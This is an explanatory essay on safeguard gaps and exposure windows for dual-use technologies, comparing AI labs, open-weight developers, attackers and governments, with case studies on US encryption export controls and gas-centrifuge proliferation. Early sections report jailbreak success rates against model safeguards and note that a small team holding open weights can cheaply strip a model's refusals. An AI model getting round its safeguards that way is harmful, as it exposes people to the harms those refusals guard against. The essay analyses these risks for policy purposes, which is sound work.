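# Safeguard gaps and the different speeds of AI labs, governments, open-source developers and attackers

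## The four groups, their speeds and the windows between them

Dual-use technologies serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Encryption protects bank transfers and also hides criminals' messages, and a program that finds software flaws is as useful to intruders as to the engineers who fix them. Societies manage such technologies with safeguards, which are anything that prevents or limits harm from a capability, such as a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question, an identity check, a software fix or a law. Safeguards take time to build, and the capability keeps spreading in the meantime, so there is often a period when the harm is possible and the protection is missing. The length of that period depends on who gets the capability and when.

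Four groups matter most in artificial intelligence. Closed AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually reach a new capability first and sell access to it. Open-source developers build models of similar ability somewhat later and publish them for anyone to download. Attackers, who may be criminals or hostile states, use whatever they can get. Governments write the rules. A fifth group, the defenders, has to act before the attackers do, and includes software companies, hospital IT departments and the volunteers who maintain free software. These groups can overlap, since a government may run one agency that breaks into computers and another that protects them.

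### What sets each group's speed

A lab releases a model when its managers decide to, which can be weeks after training ends or never. Outside rules have had little effect on the date. In 2025, twelve companies published frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, implementation can be mixed and is hard for outsiders to verify. By February 2026, only a few regulatory regimes had begun to turn such practices into legal duties, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

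A statute takes longer. Someone has to draft it, committees amend it, one or two chambers vote, and companies then usually have months or years before its duties apply. After that, an agency may still have to write detailed regulations, and opponents can challenge those in court. Most of these steps have to happen in order, so extra staff or money shortens the process less than one might expect.

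An open-source developer needs a known target and enough computing power. A lab provides the target when it shows that a model can do something, because others then know it is possible and can measure their own models against it. The computing power gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 took. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes a cycle in which closed developers pull ahead and an open developer, such as China's DeepSeek, soon nearly catches up with an update. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap between closed and open models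 at four to seven months, a figure that *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) repeats.

An attacker needs to succeed only once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes tests in which sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If attempts were independent, each would succeed just under 7 percent of the time, but the attackers would get through about 75 percent of the time with twenty attempts and 97 percent with fifty. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes things worse for the defence, but a model may refuse some requests however often people ask.

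Defenders, by contrast, have to protect every machine. A software company may write a patch, an update that removes a flaw, in an afternoon, but the patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. A hospital that updates 990 of its 1,000 computers still has ten that attackers could break into through the flaw.

### Closed and open-weight models

Training an AI model sets the values of a very large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters, and anyone who has those numbers can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model on their own machines and alter it. People often call such models "open source", although many of their developers do not publish the training data.

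Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter questions and answers, close the accounts of people who break the rules, offer a new model to a few customers first, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. These controls can fail because users find jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to answer what it should refuse) and thieves may steal the weights. Labs have responded by layering safeguards, so an attacker who gets past the model's refusals still has to get past a filter and then the people who monitor accounts.

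The only safeguards that come with downloaded weights are those that training has built into them. A model may have learned to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but a small team that holds the weights can remove the refusals cheaply, as Bernardi and colleagues point out. Unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from the model, is harder to undo. Hidden fingerprints that could help investigators trace a model are also harder to remove. Some developers leave safeguards out on purpose. The French company Mistral has released weights without them and invited users to work out their own moderation. Once weights are public, they cannot be made private again. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and within a week the model had leaked onto the internet.

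Open release also helps defenders. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), they can use the same weights to build local defences and respond faster without depending on a central provider. By the framework's account, this lowers the risk only if defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers get hold of the models. The same model could then be an acceptable risk for a prepared society but not for an unprepared one.

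Other safeguards are applied outside the model. A server patch or a rule that two people must approve access to sensitive files works just as well whether the attacker uses an open or a closed model. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures adaptation.

### Five dates and two intervals

Five dates describe most cases well enough to compare them:

1. First restricted capability: someone, usually a lab or a state, has the capability and controls who else may use it.
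2. General availability: anyone with ordinary means can have it.
3. First misuse: the earliest known harmful use.
4. Defence in place: the safeguard has reached the people it should protect.
5. Rule in force: a legal duty applies, which can be years after the vote.

Preparation time runs from when a capability is first available under restrictions to when it is generally available. The exposure window is the time when attackers can use a capability but the defence against it is not yet in place. In practice, the window has to be counted from the first known misuse, because nobody records when an attacker became able to act. The count is therefore a minimum, since earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

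In an invented example, a lab finds on day 0 that its new model can break into a common type of server. An equally capable model becomes available to anyone on day 150, and a criminal first uses one on day 170. Repairing the servers takes 200 days of work.

| | Defenders start on day 0 | Defenders start on day 150 |
|---|---|---|
| First restricted capability | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| General availability | Day 150 | Day 150 |
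| First misuse | Day 170 | Day 170 |
| Defence in place | Day 200 | Day 350 |
| Exposure window | 30 days | 180 days |

The preparation time is 150 days in both columns, but the defenders in the right-hand column use none of it. If defenders start on day *s* and need *d* days, and the first misuse comes on day *m*, the window is *s* + *d* − *m* days, or zero if that is negative. Each day of delay in starting adds a day of exposure. Even starting at once leaves a 30-day window here, because the work takes 200 days and the first misuse comes on day 170. To close that window, the defenders would have to finish the work 30 days faster, or the capability would have to stay in restricted hands 30 days longer, with the criminals again 20 days behind. The rule affects the window only if it is itself the defence or makes someone build the defence sooner. A law in force on day 700 would change neither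 figure.

Defenders also cannot start on day 0 unless someone tells them. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the window from the day a lab discloses a dangerous capability to its government to the day malicious or irresponsible people get it. They noted that government institutes at the time assessed models only before external release and could not track what labs were using internally. If the lab in the example did not disclose its discovery until day 100, the window would be 130 days, even though the formal preparation time had not changed.

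A single lag figure for open models hides differences between groups. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the lag between comparable releases, the time a particular group needs to find an adequate substitute by any route, and the date on which protection actually works. A state with its own research programme might have its substitute on day 40, while a small clinic might still be unable to afford the defensive version, or to use it legally, on day 400.

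### The pacing problem

The rule often comes last of the five dates. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), law professor Gary Marchant wrote that computing power and the speed of reading DNA had grown exponentially for decades, while legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts had become slower to react. As a result, some technologies fall under obsolete rules and others under none.

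Marchant cites the American law on ozone pollution as an example of a law that assumes conditions will not change. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to the ozone standard but made no allowance for a change in that standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically, so the drafters could have avoided the problem without foreseeing any new technology.

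In the introduction to the book, Andrew Askland argues, mainly on grounds of prudence, that the law should not wait until a product is nearly ready for sale. Officials who begin late have more to learn in less time, and their uncertainty can delay the product. By then the technology may also be "locked in", so entangled with other systems that changing it is difficult or impossible.

What counts as late depends on how quickly technologies spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use rises steeply when a technology is new to a country and then flattens, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests recent adoption.

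Adoption lags have been shrinking for a long time. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the digital revolution cannot have started the decline. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) repeated the exercise with 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, ranging from 119 years for ships to 2 for 4G mobile networks. The telephone took 51 years and the internet 6. The invention date doesn't fully explain the lag, since solar power, which dates from 1954, took 56 years and electric cars took 37.

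These lags are a loose guide to the spread of dangerous capabilities. They measure how long a country took to adopt a technology, not how long one determined person there would have needed, and people can download a file without waiting for anyone to build railways or phone masts. The lags do show how much less time lawmakers now have. A law that took ten years to pass would have been ready before the railway reached most countries, but it would have come eight years after 4G did.

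### Collingridge's dilemma

Faster lawmaking would not be enough, because lawmakers also have to know what to forbid. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, people and industries depend on it, and control is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his line "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" and treats the dilemma as, in a sense, the pacing problem in other words. The two problems differ, however, because a parliament that could legislate overnight would have solved the pacing problem but still would not know what to forbid.

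Regulators have done better since 1980 than the theory suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, lists many risks that they brought under control. New machines often emitted familiar pollutants, so regulators could still understand the harm. Aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse, but relatively few expert organisations ran them and could build precautions into every layer. The article places artificial intelligence among the difficult cases, loosely defined technologies whose harms depend on what a great many people choose to do with them. That seems right for open-weight models, but closed models run by a handful of labs look more like aviation.

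Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* explains that Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. He also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones, which is a reason not to depend on three or four labs. But his advice on correction favors limited release, because a lab that has given a new model to fifty companies can still refuse it to others, while a developer who has published the weights can no longer control who gets them.

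## Strong encryption and United States export controls, 1976 to 2015

Long before anyone released model weights, governments had to deal with information that nobody could take back once it was public. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and for most of the twentieth century it belonged almost entirely to armies and intelligence services. In the 1970s academics and companies began to develop it in the open, and the United States spent the next 25 years trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners. Unlike with nuclear weapons, the government had no scarce material or machine part to track, because an encryption method consists only of information.

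### From open research to export licences

With older ciphers, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret first had to get a shared key from one to the other. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman removed that step in 1975 and 1976 with public-key cryptography, whose effects van Oorschot traces in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*. In their key exchange, Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number and a base, such as 11 and 2. Alice picks a secret number, 3, and sends Bob the remainder when 2³ is divided by 11, which is 8. Bob picks 4 and sends the remainder for 2⁴, which is 5. Alice then raises Bob's 5 to the power 3, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4. When they divide by 11, both get the remainder 4, which becomes their key without either of them having sent it. An eavesdropper who has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5 would have to work backwards to one of the secret numbers,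 which is easy here but impractical when the prime has hundreds of digits.

In 1977 the government adopted a cipher of the older kind, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for its own sensitive but unclassified information. IBM designed the cipher, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, modified it before its adoption.

The NSA first tried to restrain the research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee warned an engineering institute that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers might break export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead. The agency also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers could voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publishing them.

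Export law worked better. The rules classed all encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate State Department licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. A licence could take weeks or months, and officials did not have to consider whether the buyer could get equivalent encryption elsewhere. Americans were free to use any encryption at home, but *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), a history by two critics of the policy, explains how the rules still weakened what they could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building two versions of a product was expensive, and foreign customers would have known that theirs was the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold everybody the weak version.

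The government justified the controls mainly on intelligence grounds. A State Department official told a court that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to hide information vital to national security, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too. Large-scale interception relies on machines to select, within a fraction of a second, which messages to record. Even weak encryption would disrupt that selection if enough people used it, so the agencies had reason to resist ciphers they could break one message at a time.

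### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. It spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that MIT Press contributed to that outcome by publishing PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not challenge its right to do so, and anyone abroad could buy the book and turn the code back into a program.

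The government then tried to offer strong encryption that it could still read. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. Two government agencies would each hold one share of a copy of every chip's key. At the start of a call the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, the key for that call in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors. Police with a wiretap could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their shares, and recover the key. To stop people leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field with a valid checksum.

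Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that this check was weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed the chip made-up fields until it accepted one. The call would then be encrypted at full strength, but the police would recover a useless field. The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the design met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while preserving lawful wiretaps.

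Clipper probably failed for reasons other than the flaw. Blaze's own account, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), lists problems that a better checksum would not have fixed. The store of keys would have been a valuable target for spies, and criminals had little reason to buy a system that the government had announced it could read. Clipper also needed a special chip at a time when software was making encryption almost free. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, a telephone attachment costing more than $1,000.

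### Key length and the DES cracker

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. Anyone can break a cipher by trying every key in turn, and each added bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. DES had 56-bit keys, 16 bits longer, so trying them all takes 65,536 times as much work.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to speed up export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer of the time could find a 40-bit key in about a month. At that rate, a 56-bit key would have taken some 5,500 years. Officials said that breaking one message encrypted with DES, which used 56-bit keys, would take months on computer networks worth millions of dollars.

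The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online, set out to test that. According to EFF, it built a machine from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips in less than a year, for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. This was a lucky search, since the average at that speed would have been a little under five days, and testing every key would have taken nine and a half. Most of the money went on one-time research and design, according to the chip company Rambus, so a second machine would have cost much less. By January 1999 the machine, working with volunteers' computers around the world, had cut the time to nearly 23 hours.

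At the 1998 machine's speed, these are the times needed to try every key:

| Key length | Where it appeared | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | The 1992 export deal | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | International limit for mass-market products, 1998 | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper | 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | What users wanted by the late 1990s | About 10²⁰ years |

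EFF published the machine's design only as a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime under the export rules. Two months after the test, the government loosened export controls on products with 56-bit keys. Diffie and Landau call the move "too little, too late".

### Bernstein's lawsuit and the rule of January 2000

By then, courts were considering whether the government could require licences for software at all. While a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle that was less than four printed pages long. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials answered that he needed a licence to export the program, his instructions and his academic paper. They later dropped the requirement for the paper.

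Bernstein sued, and on 6 May 1999 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two judges to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on publication because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national interest, the 90-day limit for decisions no longer applied once a case went to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

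The judgment never became settled law. The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, then sent the case back in April 2000 after the government changed its rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Other pressures mattered at least as much. Online commerce needed encryption. Volunteers around the world were writing free software, which had no single manufacturer for officials to license. The armed forces wanted to buy commercial products with good security built in. Europeans had learned of ECHELON, an American-led interception network, and wanted protection from it. In Congress, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees by 1999. By announcing its own change that September, the administration could keep control of the details.

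The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000. The rule let companies sell encryption of any key length to private users abroad, usually after a technical review. People who published open-source code only had to notify the bureau, which they could do by email. Some sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and the embargo on seven countries remained in place.

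### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

The new rule let companies sell strong encryption, but weakened versions were already in software around the world. The protocols that protect web pages, SSL and its successor TLS, included "export" settings with public keys of at most 512 bits. The length of a public key isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because attackers break it by solving a mathematical problem, which is quicker than trying every value. By Diffie and Landau's conversion, a 512-bit public key is weaker than an ordinary 64-bit key. Many servers kept the export settings so that old browsers could still connect. This looked harmless because modern browsers never requested those settings.

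On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that used weak export keys. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server could pose as the browser and ask the server for an export key. Because of bugs, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could break the key in several hours. Since servers usually kept one export key until they restarted, the attacker could then read the traffic of every vulnerable visitor within reach. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the key of the NSA's own website for about $100, which let them insert content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's network.

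Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers that accepted export keys. When the FREAK vulnerability was announced, 36.7 percent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted them. About a week later, 6.5 percent did. Most of the affected sites ran on large content networks such as Akamai, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability*, so a few companies could fix many sites at once. Among the million most popular sites, the share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent.

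A second attack, Logjam, became public on 20 May 2015. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, traced it to the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs was exposed. The attack targets Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. Most of the computation needed to break an exchange depends only on the prime (11 in the example above), and nearly all the vulnerable servers used one of two 512-bit primes. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Of the million most popular sites, 8.4 percent were vulnerable. The more common of the two primes had entered the Apache web server software in 2005, five years after the end of the export rule that had prompted such short keys. The researchers also read test connections to the FBI's website, which used a third weak prime until April 2015.

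### Whose predictions held

The critics were right that weak encryption would endanger people other than its intended targets. EFF had warned in 1998 that continued reliance on DES and weaker ciphers would put critical infrastructure at risk. In 2015 the exposed sites included those of the two agencies with perhaps the most to gain from weak encryption. The critics were also right that the knowledge would spread. EFF cited a December 1997 count of 281 foreign products that used DES. Their fear that spies would steal Clipper's stored keys was never tested, because hardly anyone bought the chip.

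Police fears about encryption had not come true a decade after the controls ended. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, which recorded encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases. It never stopped investigators from getting the evidence, because they could usually find the unencrypted message, or its key, on someone's computer. That count covers only police wiretaps and predates messaging apps that encrypt conversations by default. The controls were originally meant to protect foreign intelligence gathering, and outsiders cannot check how much of that intelligence the United States lost.

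Although the policy eventually collapsed, Diffie and Landau, who opposed it, judge that it succeeded in holding back the widespread use of encryption for forty of its fifty years. Anyone determined enough could get PGP in 1991, but people who relied on whatever came with their computer had to wait for companies to build in strong encryption.

### The five dates

The encryption that the government wanted to restrict became available at a different time from the ability to break the weak keys that its rules encouraged.

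| | Strong encryption | Breaking 512-bit export keys |
|---|---|---|
| First restricted capability | Military use, before the 1970s | 1990s, when only the NSA was meant to manage it |
| General availability | 1976 for the public-key method, 1991 for PGP | By 2015, for about $100 |
| First misuse | No reliable date | No known criminal use; researchers' demonstrations in 2015 |
| Defence in place | No single date; police found other ways to the evidence | Browser fixes from March 2015, server fixes incomplete |
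| Rule in force | Before 1976, relaxed on 14 January 2000 | None |

In the first column, the rule came before the public capability, the reverse of the usual order, but still failed to contain that capability. In the second column, counting from the first known misuse gives an exposure window of zero, which is plainly too low. FREAK appeared more than fifteen years after the January 2000 rule, which allowed companies to sell strong keys but did not require anyone to remove the weak ones.

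## Gas centrifuges and the slow spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than strong encryption did, and more slowly than the people in charge of them expected. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026). South Africa also built nuclear weapons, but later gave them up.

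Lack of technical knowledge does not explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s engineers have had the gas centrifuge, a cheap and easily hidden machine for making bomb material. R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, traced its development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic one without foreign help. Other scholars think that export controls did much to keep the number low. Whether the main reason was export controls or states' own choices matters for other technologies, because governments can control exports more directly than they can control what other governments want.

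### Bomb material and the machines that make it

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction. Making that material is the most difficult step in building a weapon, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The material can be plutonium, which comes from reactors, or uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for most power reactors and to a far higher level for weapons. The two kinds of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by their small difference in weight. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form inside a tube, and the heavier kind drifts towards the wall. Each machine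 separates only a little, so a plant links many together.

A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could supply dozens of weapons a year. Because a government can have a legitimate reason to own centrifuges, inspectors have to judge its intentions.

The first enrichment plants were too large to hide. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used an older method called gaseous diffusion. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, and in 2014 might have cost as little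 as $20 million.

### Why drawings were not enough

Unlike someone with a copy of an encryption program, someone with centrifuge drawings still has to build the machine. That takes strong, light materials that few ordinary factories stock, and parts accurate enough to survive very high speeds. American scientists considered centrifuges during the Second World War but dropped them, partly because the trial models kept breaking down.

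The drawings also leave out tacit knowledge, which Alexander Montgomery stresses in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. This is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. A drawing gives a dimension without explaining why the designer chose it or which errors are harmless, so a team without that experience has to learn these things by breaking machines.

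A finished centrifuge plant looks like any other industrial building and, according to Wood and colleagues, uses about as much power for its floor area as a food services facility, so outsiders can rarely find one unless they already know where it is. Purchases for a centrifuge programme are easier to detect. North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions revealed their purpose, and Montgomery thinks governments could have used that clue to constrain the programme if they had handled it better.

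### The secrecy agreement of 1960

The United States tried to stop centrifuge exports while the machines were still of little practical use. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) uses declassified papers to show that Brazil wanted to buy three from a firm in occupied West Germany in 1954, and that the State Department had the sale blocked. Those machines would have needed many years to make enough material for one bomb.

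By 1960 the technology was better. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had taken prisoner in the war, had helped solve the reliability problem in Soviet laboratories and then repeated the work at the University of Virginia. In February 1960 Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that highly industrial countries such as Germany or Sweden would need about 5 years to produce bomb material. Israel or Brazil would need about 6.5 years, and Cuba or Egypt about 8, with help from an industrial country.

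That year the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to classify their centrifuge research. Its chairman, John McCone, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying". Many others shared his doubt. British experts later pointed out that enough information was already public for someone to build an inefficient machine, and TIME's *Atoms at Retail* reported that no expert believed the knowledge could be "regulated away". Details of the talks leaked to a trade publication, which infuriated the Germans, but they went ahead anyway. The four governments had an informal agreement by early 1961. American officials limited access to the research, and by late 1966 only 495 Americans held clearances for centrifuge work, against 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

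### Khan's copies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they expected help with civilian nuclear power, and eventual disarmament by the states that had the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975 to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. The test also spurred Pakistan's weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. In 1974 he gained access to centrifuge designs, according to Nuclear Engineering International's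 *Tracking the technology*. He copied blueprints and left for Pakistan in December 1975, fifteen years after the secrecy agreement.

Khan had stolen plans rather than a working centrifuge. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and Montgomery describes the plans as incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan could not make many of the parts, so Khan's organisation bought them abroad through a network of suppliers that foreign intelligence services could watch. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

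Khan also sold his technology to other countries. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and kept the programme secret for more than 15 years. Iraq turned Khan down for fear of a trap, but Libya bought from him. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that he was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they tracked centrifuge parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, which the authorities intercepted. Libya then agreed to dismantle its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. In 2004 a United Nations resolution required every state to make such private trafficking a crime.

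| | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|
| First restricted capability | Soviet laboratories in the 1950s, Western governments soon after |
| General availability | 1970s and 1980s for states, by Kemp's account; never for private persons |
| First misuse | Khan's copying of designs, by 1975 |
| Defence in place | Break-up of Khan's network from 2003; partial |
| Rule in force | Secrecy from 1960, the treaty from 1970, the duty to punish traffickers from 2004 |

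The exposure window is 28 years, counted from Khan's departure to the seizure of the ship. The agencies deliberately left it open for the last three years because they were watching the network. By Montgomery's account, they let the network run until it seemed dangerous. "Defence" means less here than it does for a software flaw, because Pakistan kept its weapons and Iran kept its centrifuges.

### Kemp's evidence

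Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and, as he told MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that technology was once a barrier, but that this barrier eroded during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary machine tools became better than a basic centrifuge requires. Fourteen countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes him. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat who reviewed Kemp's article, counts thirteen of twenty that had no outside help. The difference may only reflect how the two summaries count, and it does not affect the argument.

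Programmes that worked out a basic design for themselves took two years on average, according to Montgomery's summary of Kemp, while Pakistan took six to complete the design that grew out of Khan's stolen drawings. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Pakistan was attempting a more complicated machine, but it suggests that the drawings saved less time than their reputation implies and may have delayed the programme.

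If so many countries could have built the bomb, most must have chosen not to. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons. Kemp thinks that most such governments valued their economic and security ties with the United States and others above a weapon they did not urgently need, and that the general condemnation of nuclear weapons since 1945 also mattered. Libya, and possibly Iraq, had the motive, but their own bureaucracies and politics held them back. Kemp would therefore put more effort into addressing the threats and the desire for status that make governments want a bomb.

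Union Carbide's forecast supports him. The company estimated that all six countries it named as examples could have made bomb material by 1968. Of the six, only Israel has nuclear weapons today, and it is thought to have used plutonium.

### The case for controls

Kemp's sample mixes countries that wanted a bomb with countries that mainly wanted nuclear fuel or the option to build a bomb later. Few of those that wanted a bomb were self-reliant. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* (2003), from the Institute for Science and International Security, judged that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and depended on buying abroad. At an event recorded in Carnegie's *Parsing Hype* (2010), Matthew Kroenig likewise attributed much of the danger to help from other states.

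Iraq's experience is evidence against the view that public information is enough to build a gas centrifuge. Its program started in 1987 with an old, unclassified American design, and by early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Iraq turned to German engineers, and with their help it tested a modified Urenco design in the days before the Gulf War of January 1991, about three and a half years after the program began.

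Eliza Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, gives the broadest account of why supply mattered. Where many countries sell nuclear technology and no cartel restrains them, they compete for customers and relax their conditions, but the great powers can close the market if they cooperate. In *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe dates the competitive period to 1945–1974, a regulated one to 1975–1990 and a tightly controlled one to 1991–2014. China, India and Israel got what they needed during the competitive period, while Brazil and Iraq came later and faced suppliers who cooperated.

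Kemp can answer that buying abroad does not prove a country needed to. Montgomery goes further, arguing that Khan's customers wanted a shortcut because they lacked confidence in their own engineers, and that it gave them poor designs, worn parts and a supply chain full of foreign informants. On this view, the spread of centrifuges slowed the spread of the bomb. This may overstate the effect. Iran was testing its first full set of linked machines in 2006, nineteen years after the first delivery, but part of the delay came from a suspension it had agreed with other governments, and nobody can know how far it would have got alone.

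The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kemp accepts that export controls keep the best centrifuges from spreading and hinder badly run programmes. Jenkins largely agrees with him, and describes controls as a hurdle that forces a state to develop the technology at home and spend time dealing with faults. A delay of a few years also gives diplomats time to negotiate, as in Libya, so it is hard to separate the effects of supply controls from those of states' motives in the historical record.

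Kennedy's forecast doesn't settle the matter either, because he was counting bombs made by any route. Pakistan is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states whose first weapon came from centrifuges. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium. The count of nine shows that something limited the spread, and Kemp's twenty countries make it unlikely that technical difficulty was the only cause.

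Both explanations give reasons to worry that the number of nuclear-armed states will grow. Gheorghe warns that rivalry among several great powers is bringing back the competitive nuclear market. On motive, DW (2026) reports that SIPRI's researchers see more governments turning to nuclear weapons for their defence, with Finland and Sweden as examples of sharp policy change since 2022.

### Machines, instructions and working files

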